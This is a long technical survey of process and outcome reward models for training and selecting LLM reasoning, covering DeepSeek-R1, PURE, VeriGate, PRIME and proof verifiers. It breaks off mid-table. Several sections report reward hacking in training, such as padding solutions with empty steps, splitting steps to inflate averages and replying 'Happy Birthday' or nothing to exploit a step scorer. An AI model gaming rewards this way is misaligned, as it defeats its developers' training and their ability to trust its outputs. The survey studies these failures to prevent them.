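The number of samples beyond which selection stops improving varies between studies. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that best-of-N usually plateaus at several hundred solutions, citing work from 2024. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), accuracy with ordinary ORMs and PRMs levelled off and sometimes fell as the number of solutions rose to 512. OpenAI's PRM was tested in more favourable conditions, and its lead over voting was still growing at 1,860 solutions.

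Beam search can fall behind plain sampling when each method produces as few as 16 solutions per problem. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the methods using two 7-billion-parameter models and process reward models trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data. They measured the percentage of problems for which at least one finished solution was right. On GSM8K, beam search was more than 20 points ahead with one solution per problem, but behind with 16 and about 5 points behind with 32. On MATH, it was nearly 30 points behind with 32.

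This measure puts beam search at a disadvantage because its surviving paths often share their early steps and so fail together. It also doesn't test whether anyone could pick the right solution from the more varied pool. However, beam search had eight candidate steps for every path it kept, so it used much more computing per finished solution. In a related test with a scorer trained on outcomes, 77% to 89% of failed searches had a promising path available at every step but dropped all the promising paths at some point.

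### Search against a larger model

In 2024, many researchers hoped that search would let small models replace large ones. Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. They gave both the same total computing power, including pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The money saved on pretraining the small model could then pay for search. If $M$ is the ratio of the models' sizes and $D$ counts tokens, the small model can spend

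$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretraining}}}{D_{\text{answers}}}\,(M-1)$$

times its usual computing power on answers. For a model that will write only 0.16 times as many tokens in use as it read in pretraining, this is about 258 times. For one that will write 22 times as many, it is only about 16 times, because most of the cost comes from answering.

Search therefore generally did better on easy and medium questions and for lightly used models, while the larger model tended to do better on hard questions and under heavy use. The comparison favored search because it used known answers, which aren't available for new questions, to sort the questions by difficulty and pick the best search method for each group. The researchers could also estimate difficulty from the PRM's scores, but this took 2,048 samples per question, and they didn't count that computation.

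### When the model checks its own work

Reasoning models trained on outcomes now do much of this searching inside one trace. They try an approach and backtrack when it runs into a problem, without a separate program deciding which branch to continue. These traces are harder to score with a PRM, because it may reject a good one for a mistake that the model later corrected.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, used Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose among 8 to 64 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. They report that existing PRMs often did worse than majority voting on these models' answers. The PRM was probably a weaker judge than the reasoning models themselves, which averaged 83.5 and 83.7 on ProcessBench when asked to find mistakes, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

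Letting the models score their own answers worked better, especially with many samples. On difficult problems, though, fewer than 10% of the solutions they accepted were right, because models often can't recognize a correct solution to a problem they can't solve.

Other ways of selecting long traces don't judge the steps. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) divides each answer's number of votes by the logarithm of the length of its solutions, so five solutions of 3,000 tokens narrowly beat six of 16,000. With 16 traces per question, this did better than ordinary voting, particularly on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. *Re-FORC* (2025) trains a model to forecast the reward from continuing a trace, and gives more tokens to the traces that look most promising. It beat majority voting for most budgets with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Scoring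 unfinished work can therefore still be useful when the score forecasts the result instead of judging the step.

### The same budget spent three ways

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can sample more solutions and vote, use a PRM to choose among fewer, or let the model write one longer trace. Many comparisons count only the text the policy writes, so they understate the computation needed to use a PRM. For models of the same size, reading a token takes roughly as much computation as writing one, although reading is faster because the model can process many tokens at once. Best-of-8 with a PRM as large as the policy therefore takes about as much computation as a vote over 16 solutions. Cinquin and colleagues found best-of-8 to be 1.3 points better than a vote over eight, but doubling the number of votes might remove some of that lead.

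A PRM that writes critiques uses far more compute. The beam search in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tries four candidates at each of up to 20 steps, so it makes up to 80 judgements for each path it keeps. At 1,800 tokens per critique, as in the TIPS experiments, 80 judgements would take 144,000 tokens. That is enough to generate 288 solutions of 500 tokens each.

Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its own answers and found that a series of revisions worked slightly better than the same number of independent attempts. However, the model changed about 38% of right answers to wrong ones in the next revision, so the researchers still needed voting or a reward model to choose an answer from the series. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, while harder questions also needed some independent attempts.

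*s1* (2025) made a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model keep reasoning by blocking its attempts to stop and adding the word "Wait". Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, or two more of the 30 problems. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking too many attempts to stop could send the model into loops. Majority voting over 64 answers from the model it was built on was less accurate, but that model hadn't been trained to reason at length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of longer reasoning.

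In another experiment with the s1 model, tree search guided by a reward model improved more with extra computation than either majority voting or longer reasoning. This is the most direct comparison of the three methods, but it used only one model, from early 2025. The later results from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B count against PRMs that only choose among finished answers. Both findings could be true, since guided search changes which solutions the model writes, while a PRM that reranks finished solutions can't add a correct one.

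## Why the training of reasoning models moved to outcome rewards

In February 2024, DeepSeek reported that a small mathematics model learned more from rewards on each step than from rewards on the final result. Less than a year later, the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between tags. By 2026, open reasoning models in mathematics and code were usually rewarded for correct answers. DeepSeek published its reasons for the change, and other evidence is relevant to several of them.

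### Step rewards on short solutions

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced two versions of GRPO, the method later used to train R1-Zero. In the outcome version, a reward model scores the finished solution. In the process version, a PRM scores each step, and GRPO normalizes the step scores across the group of sampled solutions. Each token's credit is the sum of the normalized scores from its step to the end of the solution. If a solution has three steps with normalized scores of +1, +1 and −1, tokens in the first step get +1, those in the second get 0 and those in the third get −1.

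The process version did better on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, though the paper shows the gain only in a chart. The outcome version took its score from a learned model that DeepSeek had trained on answer checks. The experiment therefore compared two learned reward models and didn't test whether a PRM would beat the answer checks themselves, which R1-Zero later used as a reward.

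The solutions were also short. DeepSeek capped them at 1,024 tokens in its main run, while R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536. Summing step scores can reward a model for adding filler, and a model with room for thousands of steps could add a lot of it.

*DeepSeekMath* already mentions two problems that came up again with R1. First, the reward model might no longer be good enough once the policy had changed, so the researchers tried retraining it on new solutions mixed with 10% of the old data. Second, they estimated that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were wrong, even though trained annotators had produced them.

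### What answer checks achieved

Training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. Accuracy and the length of the reasoning traces both jumped after 8,200 training rounds, when DeepSeek doubled their maximum length. DeepSeek had skipped the usual first stage of imitating worked solutions because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones.

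According to *DeepSeek-R1*, however, the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. Starting ability seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, while models of 32 billion or more improved substantially. Size can't be the whole explanation, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics also improved a lot after about 10,000 updates.

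A model can learn from outcome rewards only if it sometimes gets the answer right. Better base models may therefore explain the timing of the move to outcome rewards as much as any fault in process reward models.

### The reasons DeepSeek gave

*DeepSeek-R1* lists three difficulties with PRMs:

1. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people are too slow and expensive to collect at scale.
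3. A policy in training will exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found process reward models good at reranking finished answers and guiding search, but thought they added too little in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. It reported no numbers from the attempt, and cautioned that its failures don't show that these methods can't produce good reasoning models.

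Reward hacking is the best-supported of the three. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests in only the final 400 of 1,700 rounds, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Those models scored whole responses, so this is evidence about learned reward models in general rather than PRMs in particular. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found the same problem with PRMs. When they combined the step scores into one reward and trained on it, the PRM's scores rose while the results of answer checks stayed flat. But DeepSeek's claim that hacking is inevitable goes too far, because Gadetsky and colleagues trained one small model against a PRM and gained 4 points over answer checks.

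Retraining the PRM as the policy changes would help, but it requires new labels. R1-Zero generated 512 attempts in each round. If the average trace had 5,000 tokens and each step had 50, one round would contain 51,200 steps, and a set of labels as large as PRM800K would cover fewer than 16 of the 10,400 rounds. A developer would label only a sample of the steps, but would need a new sample whenever the policy had changed enough that the PRM scored its steps incorrectly.

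There is also evidence that judging steps is hard. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH500, but that many correct solutions to harder problems got low scores. *Right Is Not Enough* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify unsound solutions to olympiad-level problems. The model got an F1 of 75.9, which here combines the share of flagged solutions that were unsound with the share of unsound solutions that were flagged. That score is poor, because about 60% of the solutions to the answer-finding problems, which made up most of the test, were unsound, and a judge that rejected every solution to those problems would score about 75. Checking one step at a time raised the model's F1 to 83.4.

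When attempts are easy to score, a developer can also sample more of them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, conjectures that, on a fixed budget, many attempts with one score each may be better for short reasoning tasks, while fewer attempts with detailed credit may be better for long tasks in which a model acts as an agent. R1-Zero's traces can be very long, so it isn't obvious which case applies to them.

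### The failed tree search

DeepSeek also tried to train a model using Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags so a program could search over them. A previously trained value model guided the search towards an answer. They then trained both the policy and the value model on the questions and the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

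A similar loop had worked for AlphaGo, but a game offers a limited number of moves at each turn, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, which could leave it stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. A bigger problem was the value model that guided every step, because DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough for the loop to keep improving. DeepSeek concluded that search with a pre-trained value model can improve answers, but that it remains difficult for a model to improve repeatedly through its own searches.

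### A mistake and its correction

Step labels fit a solution that goes straight from the problem to the answer. Reasoning models often try something, notice that it's wrong and go back. For the $40 shirt with 25% off and $5 for delivery, such a trace might contain these lines:

| Line of the trace | Label under the first-mistake rule | Label if judged given the lines before it |
|---|---|---|
| The discount is $8 | Wrong | Wrong |
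| The reduced price is $32 | Wrong | Right |
| Wait, 25% of $40 is $10 | Wrong | Right |
| The reduced price is $30 | Wrong | Right |
| The total is $35 | Wrong | Right |

A solution that makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer is good reasoning despite the bad step. Uesato and colleagues' rule marks even the correction as wrong, and PRM800K's labels would stop before reaching it. Judging each line separately credits the correction, but the solution still fails if its worst step determines its score, whereas it passes a check of the final answer.

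Training on labels that mark the first mistake would presumably teach a model to avoid writing anything it might have to retract. That could discourage the checking and backtracking that appeared in R1-Zero's traces, where the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent partway through training. Longer traces also contain more lines that are hard to label because they are false but were worth trying, as when a model supposes that a number is even, finds a contradiction and drops the idea.

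Rewarding progress avoids some of this problem. In the earlier version of the example, the wrong discount lowered the chance of success from 0.65 to 0.20. If the correction raises it to 0.80, the two steps earn −0.45 and +0.60. The total of +0.15 is what the right discount would have earned in one step, so the model gains nothing by making mistakes in order to fix them.

But these rewards depend on estimating success from an unfinished trace. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that such estimates become less feasible in long traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The rewards also depend on where a step leads, which is incompatible with the safety argument. Gan and colleagues' PRM, which can give credit for repairing an error, stays closer to judging the steps themselves.

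Self-correction is therefore a strong objection to the step labels people had in 2023, and a weaker one to step rewards in general.

### Who else made the change

Kimi k1.5, another Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, also used no PRMs, value functions or tree search. Its developers credited its results to longer contexts and better policy optimization. The strong results that two separate teams got from a simpler method probably persuaded other developers more than DeepSeek's list of difficulties did. By August 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) could treat answer checks and program tests as the established foundation in mathematics and code, and focus on how to get rewards for everything else.

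DeepSeek used more than answer checks to train R1, the more general model it built after R1-Zero. It first trained the model on thousands of reasoning traces rewritten in a conversational style. Later, one learned reward model scored the helpfulness of R1's final summaries, and another scored the safety of its whole responses, including the reasoning.

The two DeepSeek papers give reasons for choosing answer checks, but neither reports a controlled comparison with a good PRM, so none of this establishes that answer checks work better at that scale.

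Whether closed laboratories chose outcome rewards is partly guesswork, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about the rewards they use to train reasoning models. OpenAI had made the best-known case for step labels in 2023, and it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Agrawal and colleagues cite o1 as an example of progress through verifiable rewards, but outsiders' descriptions are not enough to rule out that a PRM also played a part. It is just as speculative to assume that OpenAI used a successor to PRM800K because it had collected the original dataset.

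### Tasks without an answer key

Checking an answer requires a reference answer to compare it with. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. For tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable reward, it used human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate, and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred rounds. Yang and colleagues add that open-ended questions and complicated agent tasks are also hard to check, because several results may be acceptable and their quality may depend on context or long-term consequences. They also note that human evaluation gets more expensive as traces get longer, so having people label each step is not an easy solution.

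### Questions that every attempt fails

The answer check gives GRPO no training signal when every attempt at a question fails. Agrawal and colleagues measured how often this happened with two Qwen models, before and after one pass of training.

| Model | Problems | Every attempt failed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
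| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

On DAPO-MATH, the harder collection, the models got no positive reward from more than three-quarters of the questions even after training. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy still applies to those questions, so the update can undo some of what the model has learned. Stronger models would fail less often, and sampling more attempts helps. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all of 16 attempts 72% of the time, but all of 64 attempts only 27% of the time. Problems that the model almost never solves need far more attempts, and so far more compute. Agrawal and colleagues instead use a PRM only when every attempt has failed, which is one of several ways to combine process and outcome rewards.

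### Right answers with unsound reasoning

Answer checks also reward right answers that a model reached through unsound reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* found sound reasoning behind only about half of the right answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and it breaks this result down by the source of the problems.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
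|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |

Graduate students with competition experience graded the reasoning, and three different experts reviewed each judgement in turn. A solution failed if it had a calculation error or a logical gap, or if the model assumed that a pattern it found in a few cases always held. Such a guess can be a sensible way to find an answer and may contain no false statement, so the failures include incomplete arguments as well as wrong ones.

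The International Mathematical Olympiad result is striking even with only 13 right answers. The answer to an Olympiad problem is hard to prove, but it may be a small number or a simple formula that a model can guess from examples. Checking only the final answers would have given all 13 solutions full marks.

Unsound solutions can also spread to other models. Developers use OpenMathReasoning as a source of worked solutions for models to imitate, and 22 of the 52 sampled solutions with right answers had unsound reasoning. Filtering by final answer would keep all 22. The paper's text gives the flawed share as 57.7%, but its table shows that 57.7% is the sound share and 42.3% is flawed.

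## Training on steps and results together

An answer check is reliable but gives no information about individual steps. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, but a policy can learn to get high scores for poor steps. Many researchers have therefore tried combining the two rewards. How they combine them matters, because some combinations give a higher reward to a page of empty steps than to a correct answer.

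### What a plain sum pays for

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. If $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $q_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$, the reward is

$$R = r_{\text{out}} + \lambda \sum_t q_t$$

Take the shirt problem again. A correct solution has three steps, and the PRM gives each one 0.9. A second attempt consists of twelve lines like "We need to find the total price", then stops without an answer. The PRM gives each line 0.95, since nothing in it is wrong. A third attempt puts the same twelve lines in front of the correct solution. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, different rules give these rewards:

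| Rule | Correct | Empty | Correct, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result plus half the sum of the scores | 2.35 | 5.70 | 8.05 |
| Result plus half the average score | 1.45 | 0.48 | 1.47 |
| Gate: the first rule, but 0 if the answer is wrong | 2.35 | 0 | 8.05 |
| Lowest score alone | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Result plus half the lowest score | 1.45 | 0.48 | 1.45 |

A plain sum gives the empty attempt more than twice the reward of the correct one. Gating the reward on a correct answer fixes that, but padding a correct solution still raises its reward. Using the lowest score instead of the sum removes the reward for padding but still gives the empty attempt slightly more than the correct one, so the answer check is also needed.

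*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that PRM rewards led to severe reward hacking, with models repeating unnecessary steps. It tests two fixes, both of which reduced the hacking. "Clip" replaces each step's score $q_t$ with $\min(q_t - \eta, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold, so most steps earn nothing and only poor ones lose reward. "Delta" rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed, as they do for advantages.

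Averaging step scores is safer than adding them, but a model can exploit the average too. In *ScalePRM* (2025), 60% of the reward came from a PRM's overall verdict and 40% from the average over steps. The models learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps. If one step in three is wrong, the average is 0.67, but splitting the two correct steps into nine raises it to 0.90. The longer solutions were also harder for the PRM to judge, and it caught only a few of the wrong steps.

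### Letting the worst step decide

*Stop Summation* explains why adding scores goes wrong even when the PRM is right about every step. Suppose three steps score 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, and the PRM has correctly identified the second as wrong. If each step is also credited with the later scores, the credits are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, so the wrong step still gets a positive number. The method in *Stop Summation*, called PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one the lowest score, and later steps nothing:

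$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(q_t,\dots,q_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is the worst of the $n$ steps. The credits become −0.6, −0.6 and 0. In practice PURE uses a smooth approximation that gives low scores much more weight.

The researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% across five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, it reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on answer checks. But every model trained on the PRM alone eventually began hacking it, and this one did so at step 270. Some learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless opening before it can detect that no solution follows.

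Adding answer checks for one problem in ten prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. That is 5 points above answer checks alone, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which the model got 33 right instead of 24. The average over the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The result for the general 7-billion-parameter model is more convincing, because its 3.8-point gain was spread over four of the five benchmarks. The researchers report each model's best saved checkpoint, which probably inflates all the scores.

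Training can collapse even with an answer check. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that passed the check because they still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving such solutions a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model began repeating itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

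### Gates and schedules

A gate can pay for good steps only when the result is right:

$$R = r_{\text{out}}\,(1 + \lambda \bar q)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average step score. Among right answers, this favours those with better reasoning, and a fluent wrong answer earns nothing. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses a related idea, making the step rewards themselves depend on the final outcome. In its experiments, rewards from an ordinary PRM rose quickly while the model's output became repetitive and its accuracy fell. With the linked rewards, training remained stable.

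A gate of this kind doesn't help when every attempt at a question fails. VeriGate, the May 2026 method from Agrawal and colleagues, does the opposite. It trains with ordinary GRPO unless all the attempts at a question are wrong, and only then uses the PRM to compare them. For step $j$ of attempt $i$, it adds up the scores from that step onwards and compares the total with the average over all steps in the group:

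$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} q_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\text{std}(c)}$$

Agrawal and colleagues prove that inflating a PRM's scores doesn't change these advantages if it shifts or scales all the totals for a question in the same way. The proof doesn't cover padding. Suppose two failed attempts have 3 and 10 steps, all scoring 0.9. The average total across the 13 steps is 4.2, so every step of the short attempt loses credit, while the first six steps of the long one gain it. The gate limits the damage because the PRM matters only for questions where every attempt fails.

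They trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and compared VeriGate with GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the plain averages of the reported accuracies:

| Training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer checks only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, answer checks only | 26.6% | Not reported |
| PRM scores multiplied into one reward | 10.0% | 40.9% |
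| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% | Not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, and the absolute gains are 3.0 and 1.6 points. For the larger model, most of the 12% comes from solving three AIME problems instead of two, which counts as a 50% improvement. The smaller model's lead over Dr. GRPO is only 1.2 points. Agrawal and colleagues gave the methods the same number of attempts per question but didn't match their computing power, and the PRM was nearly five times the size of the smaller policy. They also tried adding the answer reward to every step's score without a gate, and found no consistent benefit at any weight.

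The evidence that VeriGate reduces hacking is stronger. On hard problems, the model trained on multiplied scores averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in its training, but only 0.03 from *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM. The model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models got less than 2% of the answers right, so the smaller gap shows that VeriGate reduced exploitation of one PRM, and perhaps improved reasoning, but not that it improved results.

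Another approach is to use step rewards early in training and then phase them out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on a model that edits videos using tools. With a fixed weight on the process reward, the model did worse than one trained with outcome-only GRPO on every type of task but one. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. It kept calling tools to gather evidence, but often stopped before committing to a final edit. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The model also reasoned longer and reflected more often than with a fixed weight, so it kept some of the habits the step rewards had encouraged.

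### Updating the step scorer from results

PRIME deals with hacking by retraining the PRM throughout the run. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use an implicit PRM, the kind that learns from whole-solution labels, because the answer checks already provide those. In each round:

1. The policy writes four attempts at each question, and a program checks the answers.
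2. A filter drops questions that are too easy or too hard.
3. The PRM scores every token, and trains on the results of the same attempts.
4. The policy trains on both rewards.

The advantage of token $t$ in attempt $i$ is

$$A^i_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\left(r^i_s - \bar r^{\,-i}\right) + \left(r^i_{\text{out}} - \bar r^{\,-i}_{\text{out}}\right)$$

where $r^i_s$ is the PRM's reward for token $s$, $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of later tokens, and the bars are averages over the other attempts. If one of the four attempts is right, the second term is +1 for that attempt and −0.33 for each of the others. The first term then adjusts the credit of individual tokens.

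A frozen PRM became less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the policy changed, while updated PRMs became more accurate. Starting the PRM as a copy of the initial policy worked better than first training it on 500,000 extra examples.

After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the same method with answer checks only. Its lead was 3.7 points in an 800-step run and about 4.4 points with 16 attempts per question. But based on the reported timings, each PRIME step took about 28% longer, so PRIME would have completed about 187 steps in the time the baseline needed for 240. PRIME scored 36.5% after 160 steps, so its lead at equal training time was probably smaller than 4 points. Its advantage was stronger in training reward, where it reached the baseline's final level in 40% of the steps, or about half the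 time.

PRIME scores each token, but those scores come entirely from results, so it is process-based only in form. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels did not further improve an implicit PRM, but those labels also come from results.

### Labels for both steps and answers

Step-KTO trains on labelled solutions instead of adding rewards during reinforcement learning. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, sample eight solutions to each problem and check the answers with a program. They also ask a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label each step right or wrong. Let $\rho$ be the log of how many times more probable a step is under the policy than under a reference copy, and let $z$ be a baseline for the policy's overall drift. With the weights set to 1, the loss for a step is

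$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z)) & \text{if the step is right} \\ 1 - \sigma(\beta(z - \rho)) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A similar loss applies to the whole solution, based on its final answer, and training minimizes the total of the two. With $\beta = 1$ and $z = 0$, making a right step twice as probable as in the reference reduces its loss from 0.50 to 0.33. Making it ten times as probable reduces the loss only to 0.09. The gain from any one step therefore levels off, which limits how far the policy can exploit a wrong label.

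Lin and colleagues report that accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.4% to 63.2% after several rounds of sampling and training. Some of this gain may come from the judge, a large model that also sees the reference solution. Its labels contain information that an answer check doesn't provide.

### Proofs, and a check on the checker

Proof problems often have no final answer to check, or state it in the question, so the reward has to depend on the reasoning itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier to read a whole proof, list its problems and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored proofs for the initial training data. If the mathematician's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$.

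This has the same weakness as rewarding a final answer. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the errors it lists. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became a product:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

An invented criticism now lowers the verifier's reward even when its score is right. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores, although the meta-verifier itself measured that quality.

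The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. If $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ is the reward for the self-assessment, then for a correctly formatted response

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z, \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The model gets a small reward for being honest about a failed proof and a much larger one for fixing it. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately, but 0 if the model claims that the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

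As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to check the problems identified in each analysis. They gave a proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a real problem. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human labels.

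Given a large amount of computing power, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs. For each problem, the search started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best for up to 16 rounds, so these results depend on search as well as training.

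The verifier gives the whole proof one score based on its reasoning. The method is process-based in that the score depends on the reasoning, but it does not score each step separately. It also evaluates only the finished proof, not the thinking that produced it.

### Rubrics

The verifier's scoring guide is an example of a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies to a response. Yang and colleagues describe rubrics as a way to reuse human standards across many attempts at tasks with no exact answer, such as open-ended questions. If $c_k$ records how well a response meets criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, a simple rubric reward is

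$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for the shirt problem might give two points for the right discount, two for subtracting it, one for adding delivery and five for the answer $35. The first three criteria cover the steps, and the last covers the result. A solution that reaches $35 without getting any of the steps right would get 5 out of 10.

A rubric is process-based to the extent that its criteria cover the merits of the work, such as whether each inference follows from the last, rather than its results, such as whether a business plan made money. Even with good criteria, the grader may give only a total score, and GRPO would then give every token the same credit. For full process-based supervision, the grader would also have to identify which step met or failed each criterion, and training would have to use that information.

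### Gains against stronger baselines

The most consistent finding is that a mixture with enough weight on results is safer than a PRM alone. PURE needed answer checks for only a tenth of its problems, but without its gate, VeriGate did worse than GRPO. Several studies also found faster early learning. PURE reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the training steps needed with answer checks, and process advantage verifiers also learned from fewer samples. Counting training steps leaves out the compute used to run or train the PRM, but PRIME's training reward still rose faster when Cui and colleagues measured time instead.

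The gains in final accuracy are less certain. *Stop Summation* lists PRIME's final model at 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, but training the same Qwen base model using only checks of its final answers gave 48.3%. Before applying PRIME, Cui and colleagues had trained their model to imitate worked solutions, after which it scored 66.2% on MATH500. *Stop Summation* measured the original base model at 71.8%. PRIME may therefore have beaten its own baseline partly because it recovered faster from a poor start.

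VeriGate's baseline also looks weak. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.7% on MATH500 after GRPO, while *Stop Summation* reported 71.4% for the general Qwen base model of the same size before any reinforcement learning. Some of the gap could be explained by the different model versions and by how answers were generated, since Agrawal and colleagues sampled them while *Stop Summation* took the most likely text. Still, it is hard to know whether VeriGate would improve a well-tuned model.

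*ScalePRM* reports a stronger result, with a reward from a critique-writing PRM beating answer checks on every benchmark, again with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. A PRM trained on human labels or a larger model's judgements can pass on knowledge that answer checks don't contain. To measure the benefit of scoring steps separately, researchers would need to give the outcome-only baseline the same knowledge, for example by first training it on the larger model's solutions.

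## Step rewards in code, science and multi-step agents

A wrong line of algebra does no harm outside the page, but an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) can edit files, send emails or start experiments. Some of these actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The same action can also have different effects at different times, because a website may be down or a customer may change her mind. An agent can therefore do everything right and still fail, or succeed after doing damage that nobody measures.

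### What counts as a correct step

A step in a proof is correct if it follows from the earlier ones, but an agent's step has to be judged partly by what the agent could have known. For example, opening a valid web address is reasonable even if the server returns an error.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 expert-labelled steps from 1,000 runs, on tasks ranging from web research to customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Later steps that depend on an error also get −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Correcting an earlier mistake gets +1, so an agent can recover from an error, unlike under the first-mistake rule in mathematics.

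Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. In successful web-research runs, 12.4% of the steps were wrong, and in failed runs on a test of tool calls, 64.3% were correct. A reward based only on the result would credit those wrong steps and penalize those correct ones.

Experiments are harder to label. A well-designed trial of a drug that turns out not to work is a good step with a disappointing result, so its label should depend on the design and on what was known beforehand.

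### A bug fixed in six actions

Suppose an online shop rejects discount codes that customers type in small letters, and an agent has to fix this.

| Action | Step judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Finds the function that checks codes | +1 |
| 2. Types a code in small letters and sees it fail | +1 |
| 3. Opens a documentation page that doesn't load | 0 |
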